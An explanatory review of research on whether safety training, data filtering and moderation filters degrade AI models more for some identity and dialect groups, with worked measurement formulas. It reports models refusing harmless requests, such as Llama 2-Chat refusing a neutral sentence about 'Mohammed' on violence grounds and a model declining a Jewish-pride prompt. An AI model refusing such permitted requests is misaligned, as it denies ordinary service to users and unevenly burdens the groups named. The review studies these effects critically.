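# Whether removing harmful content from AI models weakens them more for some demographic groups

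## What does it mean for harm removal to cost some groups more than others?

When researchers gave the chat model Llama 2-Chat the words "John got into the plane to", it completed the sentence with a flight to Hawaii. When they changed "John" to "Mohammed", it refused, on the grounds that references to harmful or violent acts were inappropriate.

*From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues, 2024) reported this pair in a study of the safety training that Meta gave the model. Language models and image generators learn from huge collections of text and pictures, mostly from the web, and some of that material is abusive, sexual or dangerous. Developers therefore take steps, called harm-removal interventions, to stop their models from producing harmful output. These interventions can also make models worse at harmless tasks, and since at least 2021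 researchers have asked whether this affects some groups more than others. The question concerns retained capability, which is how well a model still does harmless tasks after an intervention. A group here is a set of people, or of texts and images by or about them, sorted by identity, dialect or body.

### Where developers intervene

Developers can remove harmful content as early as the training data. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across a very large corpus, and developers usually filter that corpus with a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how offensive or harmful a text is. The language model is then not trained on any document the classifier rejects, including those it rejects wrongly. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained several versions of one model on a web corpus, each time dropping every document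 that scored above a chosen threshold. Their strictest threshold left 22% of the documents.

Preference and refusal training comes later, once the model can write. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to train the model to give the preferred kind of answer. For dangerous requests, that is a refusal. Developers often use a reward model, which learns to score answers as those people would. The training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The judgments can come from few people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers build these systems, mentions one safety dataset for which Peking University hired 28 annotators.

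Unlearning also changes the weights, usually after the main training is over. The developer chooses data whose influence the model should lose (the forget set) and data whose influence it should keep (the retain set), then adjusts the weights to remove the first and preserve the second. Ziems and colleagues discuss unlearning as a way to remove private information, but developers can also use it to remove dangerous knowledge. Concept erasure, the counterpart for image generators, edits the weights to stop the generator from producing a chosen concept, such as nudity.

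Other interventions do not change the model's weights. Some act during decoding, when the trained model generates text one word at a time. One method that Welbl and colleagues tested uses a small toxicity detector to shift the model's internal state at each step towards text the detector rates as harmless, while staying close to what the model would otherwise have written. Filters act outside the model. They use a separate classifier to check prompts before they reach the model, or outputs before they reach the user, and block any that the classifier rates as harmful.

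An outsider often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model's own training or from a separate component, such as a filter. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, measured refusals by GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, without knowing which was responsible. The remedy depends on the source. If a model was trained on too little text in some dialect, it may be unable to write it, and only more training will help. If the filter is too strict, the model may already write the dialect well, and the developer needs only to change the filter.

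### Who the group is

Studies of uneven harm use "group" in three senses: the people who use a system, the people a text or image is about, and the dialect a text is written in. The case of John and Mohammed concerns the people a sentence is about, and nobody had given the model the user's name.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI replayed real requests to ChatGPT as if users with different first names had sent them. They found no statistically significant difference in the quality of the answers by the gender or race that the names suggest. This does not refute Chehbouni and colleagues, who tested other models and put the names inside the sentence. Names are also only one way a model can learn who the user is. When Li and colleagues opened each conversation with a short biography, GPT-3.5 refused requests for restricted information more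 often if the biography described a woman or an Asian American.

The group a text is about can also differ from the group whose dialect it uses. Welbl and colleagues measured subject with Wikipedia sentences about people of various ethnic backgrounds, and dialect with tweets in African American English (AAE), a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation. A Wikipedia sentence about a Black actor is normally in Standard American English (SAE), the variety most studies use for comparison, and a tweet in AAE need not mention race. A filter that reacts to the names of groups will therefore flag the Wikipedia sentence but may not flag the tweet.

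*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared the two signals directly by keeping the task fixed and either stating that the user was Black or phrasing the instruction in AAE. Google's Gemma 3 refused more often when the user stated that he was Black than when he stated that he was white. Phrasing the instruction in AAE did not raise refusals in this way, though the answers were slightly more negative about their subjects. The refusal result comes from a single model, the researchers wrote the AAE wording with a language model's help, and most of the refusals they counted were evasions, such as a request for the full prompt. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a model treats a stated identity and a dialect differently, but much weaker evidence about how actual speakers of AAE fare.

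### Baseline gap and added gap

The baseline gap is the difference in performance between groups before an intervention. The added gap is how much the intervention changes that difference.

Large baseline gaps between groups exist even without harm removal. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a taxonomy of harms, cites speech recognisers with a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's model Gopher, reports the perplexity of models of several sizes on two sets of tweets, one of them aligned with African American usage. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so higher is worse. At every size, perplexity was higher on the African American-aligned tweets. Larger models did better on both sets, but the gap did not close.

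The usual explanation for a model serving some groups less well is its training data. Ziems and colleagues describe how web scraping, text-quality filters, instruction templates and preference data all favour native English speakers from wealthy Western countries. A model built this way will serve other people less well even if its developer never tries to remove harmful content.

Testing only the finished model cannot show whether harm removal weakens it more for some groups. Suppose an auditor finds that a chat model answers worse in AAE than in SAE. The whole gap may have existed before the safety training, which may even have narrowed it. To measure how much the training added to the gap, the auditor needs to test the same model with and without it.

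Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, object to earlier multilingual safety tests on these grounds. They gave harmless requests that sound risky to safety-trained models and to counterparts without the safety training, and had a judge model pick the more helpful answer. The groups they compared were languages, a case related to dialects. Safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in languages other than English, clearly with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 and less clearly with Llama 3.3. With Qwen3, helpfulness fell most in English. The direction of any gap that safety training adds therefore needs to be measured for each model.

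The groups most harmed by filtering need not be those the model predicted worst beforehand. Before any filtering, Welbl and colleagues' model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any other ethnic group they tested. Filtering the training data then worsened its predictions most for text about Hispanic Americans. By contrast, the model was already worse at predicting tweets in African American English (AAE) than tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering widened the difference.

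A gap can also widen while every group gains. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) tested models on conversations in US, Nigerian and Indian English before and after alignment, which trains a model to be helpful and harmless. The untuned models scored about the same on all three dialects, but this means little because they were right only about 5 to 8% of the time, which left hardly any room for the scores to differ. Alignment then raised scores across the dialects for the models built on Mistral, and raised them most for US English. Because alignment teaches a model to follow instructions as well as to avoid harm, comparing models before and after the whole process cannot show whether harm removal widened the gap.

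### How less insult can mean less service

Two kinds of harm to groups are relevant here. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for people of one group than for others. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* includes in this category the extra work that some users must do, such as changing how they speak so that a voice assistant understands them. A representational harm occurs when a system's output demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out.

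Most interventions against toxic text aim to reduce representational harm. A developer does not want the model to insult Muslims or gay people, and so trains or filters against text that does. But if abusive text in the data often contains the word "gay", the training or filter will treat the word itself as a sign of abuse and suppress much ordinary writing by and about gay people. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) finds this effect for both identity terms and African American English (AAE). Detoxification steers models away from both, and the models become worse at continuing text in AAE. The paper argues that such systems push people to switch dialect or hide who they are, which is a form of the extra labour described in the taxonomy.

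Chehbouni and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in chat models. Llama 1, which Meta had put less work into making safe, sometimes completed their harmless sentences with open stereotypes. Llama 2-Chat almost never did, but it refused to complete many of the sentences, most often those with Muslim names. Some representational harm also remained. If a prompt says only that Mohammed is on a plane, a refusal that mentions violence still links the name with violence, and a toxicity classifier misses this because the language is polite. Heavy suppression can also cause representational harm by making a model avoid writing about a group, which leaves that group out.

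The trade-off does not seem inevitable. Eloundou and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and found that harmful stereotypes linked to the user's name were roughly 3 to 12 times rarer afterwards. They found no significant difference in quality between groups of users in the finished models. This is evidence against the claim that removing harm weakens models more for some groups, but the study looked only at names, it came from the company that makes the models, and reinforcement learning does much besides removing harm.

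### Two directions of error

An intervention can fail a group through over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests, or under-protection, which is failing to stop harmful content that targets the group or is phrased in its dialect. A model that refuses more harmless requests does not necessarily protect better. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused about 41% of the harmless prompts in one test set and still produced unsafe answers to about 12% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B was below 1% on both measures.

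Models also protect some groups less than others. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) describes models that protect Mexican people well against hateful prompts but leave Chinese people exposed to the same attacks, although both groups are frequent targets of xenophobia. It concludes that the models have memorised which groups to defend rather than learned to reject xenophobia in general.

A model can both refuse too many harmless prompts about a group and comply with too many harmful ones. In Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, Llama-3.1-8B refused about 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, its highest rate for any group. One of these prompts was from someone who was proud to be Jewish, and a sister model, Llama-3-8B, declined to answer it, citing concerns about discrimination. Prompts about Jewish people also ranked near the top for harmful compliance by Llama-3.1-8B. The over-refusal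 is well established, since two different judge models agreed closely on it. The compliance ranking is shaky because the rates are around 0.2% and the two judges differed tenfold on how often this model complied with harmful prompts overall.

Yoon and colleagues found a broader version of the same pattern, which they call a double penalty. In most of the non-English cases they tested, safety training gave less protection than in English and reduced helpfulness more. Their data also show that a small loss of helpfulness, measured alone, can be mistaken for good calibration. Qwen3 lost less helpfulness in several other languages than in English, but safety training had also reduced harmful answers less in those languages. Yoon and colleagues attribute the small loss to safety behaviour that largely failed to activate.

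## How is an uneven loss measured?

Measuring an uneven loss takes four numbers: a score for each of two groups before the intervention, and the same two scores after it. If the groups are A and B, and the score is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, then

added gap = (B after − A after) − (B before − A before)

Suppose safety training raises refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 5% for group A and from 4% to 13% for group B. The gap between the groups grows from 2 points to 8, so training widens it by 6 points. Subtracting group A's rise (3 points) from group B's (9 points) gives the same result.

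The size of the gap depends on whether the changes are compared as ratios or as differences. If group B's refusals had risen only to 10%, both groups' rates would be two and a half times what they were, so a comparison of ratios would show no added gap, but the formula would still give 3 points. Differences suit this question better because they count the requests that the model newly refuses, which would be six in every hundred for group B and three for group A.

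An auditor who tests only the finished model can measure the 8 points but has no earlier measurement to subtract from them. Most audits test only finished models, including Al Hasan and Biswas's audit of 21 models. Developers often do not release the model as it was before safety training. Detailed measurements inside a finished model do not solve the problem either. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found differences between AAE and SAE in how models split up text, in the training signal the text produces, in reward models and in final answers. But Yang trained no models, so could not identify where the gap arises.

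Interventions outside the model are easier to measure, because a researcher can switch them off. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) ran the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 with and without a safety guardrail. They started each pair of images from the same random noise, so any difference within a pair came from the guardrail. A filter that only blocks prompts is even easier to measure. Nothing is blocked without the filter, so the gap it adds between groups is the difference in their wrongly blocked prompts, as long as the model would have answered those prompts.

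### What the measures record and miss

Measuring perplexity by group requires only text by or about each group, not human judgments. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss per token, the word or piece of a word that the model predicts at each step. Yang compared perplexity on AAE and SAE versions of the same texts. It was typically about 2.9 times as high for AAE as for SAE on a set of tweets, but only 1.65 times as high on a set of reasoning problems, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the texts. Translating the SAE texts into Khmer lowered perplexity to between 5% and 38% of its English level. This likely reflects how models split Khmer into many small pieces, most of them easy to predict from the piece before, rather than a better command of Khmer. Measuring the same text before and after an intervention avoids this problem, because the pieces stay the same.

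Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts text, which can differ from how the model behaves. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a test of six models on sentences that began in AAE. All six had lower perplexity on SAE endings than on AAE endings. But when the researchers asked the models to choose between the two, Gemma 3 picked the AAE ending 63% of the time.

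Researchers compare a filter's false positive rate (the share of harmless items it flags) and true positive rate (the share of harmful items it flags) across groups. Either rate alone can mislead. Kim and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged almost no harmless prompts in any dialect, so a test of harmless prompts alone would have found no problem. But the filter flagged 30% of the harmful prompts in Standard American English and 3 percentage points fewer in African American English. Both rates change with the threshold at which the filter blocks, and both depend on correct labels. If labellers mistook dialect for abuse, harmless items that the filter wrongly flags will be counted as correct detections.

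The usual measure for chat models is the over-refusal rate:

over-refusal rate = harmless prompts refused ÷ all harmless prompts

The denominator of an over-refusal rate is easy to get wrong. XSTest, one of the test sets that Al Hasan and Biswas used, has 450 prompts, of which 250 are harmless. The over-refusal rates they report for it are all multiples of 1/450, which suggests that they divided by all the prompts. If so, their 4.22% for Llama-3-8B would be 7.6% by their own definition, which counts only the harmless prompts.

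The definition of a refusal matters even more. Haq and Saldías found 1,743 replies that failed to do the task. Only 38 were explicit refusals, and the rest were evasions. Prompts that stated the user was white drew the most explicit refusals (15), while prompts that stated the user was Black drew the most evasions (630). Counting only explicit refusals would therefore have identified the wrong group as the worst served. Any score for answer quality also excludes refused prompts, so a group can appear well served because the model answered only that group's least sensitive prompts.

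Measuring task accuracy avoids disputes over what counts as a refusal, because each task has a right answer. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) gave models the same coding, maths, logic and planning problems in SAE and AAE. GPT-4o solved 83% of them in SAE and 72% in AAE. Most of that gap came from the planning problems, where its accuracy was 78% in SAE and 31% in AAE. When it was told to reason step by step, its accuracy on those problems was 76% in SAE and 66% in AAE. A gap in average accuracy can therefore come mostly from one type of task and one way of prompting. Accuracy also doesn't measure tone, or whether a model can write in the dialect.

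Human ratings can cover both, but the panels are usually small. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three native speakers of AAE checked 2,000 examples. All three agreed on whether two versions had the same meaning in 91% of cases, and on whether machine-written AAE sounded natural in 80%. They were all on the research team, and none came from the South.

For image generators, Kim and colleagues used CLIP, a model that places texts and images in one mathematical space, to measure how closely a picture matches a description. They scored the images produced with and without the guardrail, and counted a drop of more than 0.1 as a sign of over-censorship. They compared every image with the SAE wording of the request, even when the prompt had been in dialect, so that CLIP's own difficulties with dialect would not affect the result. As they acknowledge, a drop can also come from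 a blurred image or a change of style or layout. Conversely, if a request does not mention skin colour or body shape, a guardrail could change either one and barely affect the score.

### When groups come with different prompts

Test sets rarely contain the same proportion of toxic prompts for every group. Models refuse toxic prompts much more often than harmless ones, so a group with more toxic prompts will have a higher overall refusal rate even if the model treats every group alike. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this with a composition adjustment. A group's raw refusal rate is an average of its rates on harmless and toxic prompts, weighted by that group's own mix:

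raw rate = (refusal rate on harmless × group's harmless share) + (refusal rate on toxic × group's toxic share)

The adjustment keeps each group's two refusal rates but replaces the group's own shares with those of the whole test set. Demographers make the same adjustment when they compare death rates between a country with a young population and one with an old population. In the following example, the model refuses both groups at the same rates.

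| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic share of the group's prompts | 20% | 60% |
| Refusal rate on harmless prompts | 5% | 5% |
| Refusal rate on toxic prompts | 90% | 90% |
| Raw refusal rate | 22% | 56% |
| Refusal rate at a common 40% toxic share | 39% | 39% |

Group A's raw rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 90 = 22, and group B's is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 90 = 56. If 40% of each group's prompts were toxic, both rates would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 90 = 39. The whole raw difference of 34 points came from the larger share of toxic prompts in group B.

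Al Hasan and Biswas also report the raw rate minus the adjusted rate for each group, and describe positive values as over-protection. Their formula does not support that reading. Subtracting one weighted average from the other leaves

raw − adjusted = (refusal rate on toxic − refusal rate on harmless) × (group's toxic share − overall toxic share)

This quantity measures how far the mix of prompts distorted the raw rate. In the example, it is −17 points for group A and +17 for group B, although the model treats the two groups identically. Any unequal treatment appears in the adjusted rates.

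Even the adjusted rate is a poor measure of lost service. Of the 39 points, 36 are refusals of toxic prompts, which the developer wanted. If the model refused 10% of group B's harmless prompts instead of 5%, the adjusted rate would rise by only 3 points. Over-refusal should therefore be measured separately. Sorting prompts into only two kinds also leaves some imbalance between groups, since one group's harmless prompts may be closer to being toxic than another's.

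### Building matched prompts

Researchers can avoid much of this by writing matched versions of each prompt that differ only in the group they refer to. The simplest way is to swap a name, such as John for Mohammed. But Mohammed suggests a religion as well as an ethnicity, and other names suggest an age or a social class, so a difference in refusals shows that the model reacts to the name but not which of these it reacts to.

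Swapping one identity term for another in a sentence is more precise, but the two versions may no longer mean the same thing. "I am proud to be white" has political associations that "I am proud to be Black" does not, so it may be correct for a model to treat them differently. Identity terms can also make a prompt unnatural. For example, Haq and Saldías's prompts opened with a line stating the user's race, sex and job, which few people would write.

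Haq and Saldías's dialect prompts differed in two ways from the prompts in which the user stated that he was Black. They were written in African American English (AAE), and they left out this biography. The control in Standard American English (SAE) also left it out. The model evaded 630 prompts when the user stated that he was Black, 116 in AAE and 95 in the SAE control. Haq and Saldías attribute the low number in AAE to the dialect, which they describe as a kind of jailbreak. But the number was similarly low in the SAE control, so most of the drop probably came from removing the biography.

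Changing a prompt's dialect means rewriting the whole prompt, and speakers of the dialect produce the most trustworthy rewrites. Lin and colleagues hired 13 speakers of AAE to rewrite 1,216 problems. The speakers checked one another's work for naturalness, and other people checked that the facts were unchanged. This process is slow and expensive, so such sets are small. Speakers may also write differently when rewriting a maths problem than when asking for help. Despite the checks, Yang, who reused the set, found duplicates and some damaged questions, including one that asked for a number in the "newman conway python_function", where the original had "sequence".

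Rule-based conversion uses a program to apply known features of a dialect's grammar to SAE text. It takes little effort and is repeatable. *Multi-VALUE* (2022) covers 189 features across 50 varieties of English, and speakers of ten of those varieties judged whether the output was grammatical. The method's weakness is that speakers choose which features to use, and how many, depending on the situation, as *VALUE* (2022), an earlier set of rules for AAE, acknowledges. Converted text can therefore understate the problem. When Lin and colleagues inserted AAE features artificially, accuracy fell less than it did with the speakers' own rewrites.

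Language models can also translate the test sets. In *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o three example translations for each of five dialects and had it translate twelve test sets. Native speakers rated a sample highly for meaning and fluency. Other language models preferred these translations to rule-based ones at least 74% of the time, though language models may favour text written by other models.

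The main danger with machine translation is caricature. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models' attempts at AAE are often ungrammatical and reinforce stereotypes. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans rated how strongly texts showed features of AAE. GPT's continuations of passages from a collection of recorded speech scored 1.18 on average, while the speakers' actual words scored 0.18. Choosing which translations to keep can exaggerate the difference further. Gupta and colleagues discarded those close to the SAE original, so their results describe strongly marked dialect and may overstate the loss for someone whose writing is nearer to SAE.

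Kim and colleagues kept the translations that stayed close to Standard American English (SAE), but no native speaker checked their prompts. They had a second model translate every prompt back into SAE and found that the meaning and toxicity had barely changed. This check can detect a change of meaning but not a caricature, because an exaggerated sentence may still translate back accurately. It can also miss small additions. In one of their examples, an "unmade bed" became an "unmade bed all messed up", and a filter's toxicity score for the prompt rose from 0.07 to 0.69. Some of that rise may come from the extra words. They also ran a control with random typos to test whether filters react to any unfamiliar text.

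*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* shows how to estimate how much translation distorts a result. The researchers had a model translate 17,495 real AAE tweets into SAE and then back into AAE, and dropped the 16 for which translation failed. They then asked six language models to label the sentiment of each version, and kept only the tweets whose original and back-translated AAE versions received the same label. If bad translation had caused the differences between AAE and SAE labels, most of those differences should have disappeared. Between 82% and 95% remained, depending on the model. This is good evidence that dialect itself affects sentiment labels, but the test needs repeating for refusals.

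### How many prompts a group needs

Small gaps need large samples. To tell two refusal rates p₁ and p₂ apart, the standard formula for the number of prompts in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real one. For rates of 5% and 7%, the squared term is 7.84, the middle term is 0.0475 + 0.0651 = 0.1126, and the divisor is 0.0004, which gives about 2,200 prompts per group. Detecting an added gap of the same size takes nearly twice as many prompts in each of the four conditions if every condition uses fresh prompts, because the chance errors of four rates add up instead of those of two.

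Many test sets are well below this size. XSTest has 25 prompts in each of its categories. BOLD, which Al Hasan and Biswas also used, has 80 prompts about religious ideologies, so a 5% refusal rate would mean four refusals. ToxiGen is large enough, with about 15,000 to 21,000 prompts for each of 13 groups, roughly half of them harmless.

Matched prompts reduce the number needed. Kim et al. and Lin et al. both used McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs where the model treats both versions alike and checks whether the remaining pairs favor each version equally often. Suppose a model refuses 3% of requests in both dialects, 4% only in AAE and 2% only in SAE. The overall rates are again 7% for AAE and 5% for SAE, but about 1,200 pairs are enough.

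Testing many groups further increases the number of prompts needed. With 13 groups and 21 models there are 273 possible tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about 14 of them would appear significant by chance alone. Lin and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold the more tests there are, and the drop in AAE remained significant for every model except Llama-3-8B. Dividing the 5% threshold by 13 raises the requirement in the example above from 2,200 prompts per group to about 3,900. Researchers who report the worst-treated group of many should also retest it on new prompts, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high.

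Averages by race or sex can hide differences between intersectional groups, such as Black women. If a model refused 9% of harmless requests about Black women and white men, and 1% of those about Black men and white women, the average would be 5% for each race and each sex. Testing intersectional groups separately multiplies the number of comparisons. Five ethnic groups, two sexes and two dialects make 20 combinations, which would require 44,000 prompts at 2,200 each. Few studies attempt this. Haq and Saldías made every stated user a man with the same job, and left combinations with gender to future work.

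### Automated judges

Researchers use language models to sort replies because people can't read millions of them. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, to label each reply as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Their labels agreed closely on over-refusal, with a correlation of 0.990 between their results and a Cohen's kappa of 0.847. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. The judges' results matched much less closely on harmful compliance, where the correlation was 0.356. Kappa also varied by test set. It was 0.785 on OR-Bench, which consists mostly of harmless prompts that sound risky, 0.828 on ToxiGen, and 1.000 on XSTest and BOLD.

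Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so a human check is important. One of the researchers read 50 XSTest replies on which the judges reportedly disagreed, and sided with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. These numbers cannot be right as described. If the judges had disagreed on all 50, the two totals could not add up to more than 50, and a kappa of 1.000 on XSTest would mean that there were no disagreements to sample. The check therefore adds little to the case for either judge. Haq and Saldías did a more convincing check. They detected refusals with a list of key phrases and then read 504 replies by hand. Every reply the list had flagged was a real refusal or evasion, and it had missed about 1.5% of them.

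A judge's overall accuracy is not enough for comparing groups, because the judge may make more mistakes on one group's replies than on another's. If a model refuses 10% of harmless requests in both Standard American English and African American English, but the judge detects 95% of the refusals in the first and 80% in the second, the measured refusal rates will be 9.5% and 8%. A researcher can find such errors only by checking a sample of replies from each group by hand.

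Comparing a model's scores before and after an intervention cancels out a judge's errors only if those errors stay the same, and safety training may change them. In Al Hasan and Biswas's study, the judges disagreed mainly about replies that gave partial help or opened with a warning, and safety training tends to produce such replies.

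## Why do harm classifiers flag harmless dialect and identity words?

A toxicity classifier learns from human judgments what counts as harmful. A developer collects posts or comments, and raters, usually crowdworkers, mark each one as toxic or not. Training adjusts the classifier until its scores come close to the raters' labels. Any feature that occurs more often in the texts marked toxic will raise the score, even if the raters did not object to it. The developer then chooses a threshold, and the filter flags every text that scores above it.

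Changing the threshold at which a filter flags posts does not fix bias in the scores. *How AI Fails* (2025), a teaching tool that demonstrates dialect bias, plots a toxicity model's false positive rate at every threshold for posts in African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE). Most SAE posts scored very close to zero, while the median AAE post scored about 0.05. The false positive rate was higher for AAE at every threshold except the extremes, where a filter flags everything or nothing. A stricter or looser filter would therefore have changed only the size of the gap.

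### Wrong labels and missing examples

A classifier can learn to flag harmless text because of two faults in its labelled data, which *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* calls annotation bias and sampling bias. Annotation bias means that labels are wrong because raters who do not know a dialect mistake harmless posts for abuse. Sampling bias means that the data contain a lot of abuse aimed at a group and little ordinary conversation about it, so the classifier learns to treat the group's name as a sign of abuse even if every label is right. Better raters would fix annotation bias, but fixing sampling bias requires more harmless examples about the group.

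To see what annotation bias does, suppose a developer collects 1,000 posts in SAE and 1,000 in another dialect, and 10% of each set is harmful. The raters catch all the harmful posts, but they mislabel 2% of the harmless SAE posts and 20% of the harmless dialect posts as harmful.

| | SAE | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless posts | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless posts that raters label toxic | 18 | 180 |
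| All posts that raters label toxic | 118 (11.8%) | 280 (28%) |

If the developer drops every post labeled toxic, that removes 2% of the harmless SAE text and 20% of the harmless dialect text. Almost two thirds of the discarded dialect posts are harmless, compared with 15% of the discarded SAE posts. The developer may never notice these errors, because a test against the same raters' labels would count the discarded harmless posts as correct detections.

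### Identity terms in Wikipedia comments

Early research on sampling bias came from Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse. Its researchers had trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles, and it gave sentences such as "I am a gay man" very high toxicity scores. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the error to the mix of training comments, in which "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

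Those two percentages show how strong a signal the word had become. About 9.6% of the comments in a test sample from the same source were toxic, so the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic is roughly

0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 0.58

The same calculation gives about 48% for "queer" and 6% for "heterosexual". A classifier trained on few harmless comments containing "gay" can match most of its training labels by treating the word itself as evidence of abuse.

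Dixon and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the training data. They added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms, enough to bring each term's share of toxic text to the average. They also balanced the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. For a control version of the classifier, they added 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead. They trained each version ten times and tested it on 77,000 sentences made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I hate all ___" and "I am a ___ person, ask me anything".

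The researchers measured the unevenness by adding up the differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The total fell from 74.13 to 52.94 with the targeted passages and rose slightly, to 77.72, with the random ones. Each difference can be at most 1, so about 50 terms cannot add up to 74 in a single model, and the total probably covers all ten models. In that case, the average difference fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10 with the targeted passages. The classifier remained almost as good at telling toxic comments from harmless ones overall.

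Only the targeted passages reduced the error, which is strong evidence that missing harmless examples cause part of it. But about 70% of the unevenness remained. Two years later, *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) still found toxicity classifiers that rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic.

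### Dialect in tweets

Classifiers can make the same kind of error on posts that contain no identity term. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, give the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of African American English (AAE) understand as a harmless way of saying "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second a score of 6%.

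Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech classifiers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely raters were to label it "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

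They then trained a classifier on each collection. The first classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly flagged 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. These errors are measured against the raters' own labels, so the classifiers flagged AAE tweets that the raters had judged harmless. Sampling bias probably contributed to the errors. The first collection came from searching Twitter for a list of hate speech terms, and 77% of its tweets were labeled "offensive", which left few harmless examples in any dialect.

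Correlations cannot show whether the raters misjudged the dialect or the AAE tweets really were more offensive, so Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. One group of crowdworkers saw only the tweets, a second also saw each tweet's likely dialect, and a third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race. The share of ratings that called an AAE tweet offensive to someone was 42.5% in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third. The tweets were the same, so the information about dialect and race must have changed the ratings.

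The experiment shows that annotation bias exists and that a simple change to the instructions can reduce it, but not which ratings were right. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Labels can also reflect raters' prejudice, not just their unfamiliarity with the dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a later study by Sap and others, in which raters who held more racist beliefs were more likely to call AAE toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. Classifiers trained on such labels will flag Black speakers too often and also fail to catch some of the abuse aimed at them. The same paper cites Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, who trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found that all the classifiers predicted abuse more often in AAE.

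### When a higher flag rate is not an error

As with refusal rates, even a filter that makes no mistakes will flag more of the text about a group if more of that text is abusive. Some groups attract much more abuse than others, so a high flag rate alone is not evidence of bias.

This objection applies to some of the best-known numbers in this field. When Sap and colleagues ran their first classifier on a further 56 million tweets, it labelled AAE tweets offensive about twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English. Nobody had labelled those tweets, so the comparison shows bias only if tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average. They say in a footnote that they assume this, and that checking it would require a deep understanding of each community's norms about profanity. Their comparison of non-offensive tweets doesn't need this assumption, but it depends on the raters' labels.

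### Commercial moderation systems

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) avoid the objection by counting only texts that a filter should let through. They tested five systems: Perspective, Google's and OpenAI's moderation services, Meta's Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. Their texts included about 544,000 online comments and other short posts. They also included about 24,000 longer texts, mostly film and television plot summaries, to represent stories people might write with AI. For each of nine identity groups, they divided the false positive rate on texts about that group by the rate on all texts, so a value of 1 means parity.

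Every system wrongly flagged texts about at least one group at well above its overall rate. On the short posts, OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged texts about non-Christian religions at 2.2 times its overall rate. When Proebsting and colleagues compared all nine groups statistically, only texts about non-Christian religions fared worse in every system. The filters also tended to flag different groups for different reasons, such as self-harm for harmless texts about disability and hate for harmless texts about non-Christian religions.

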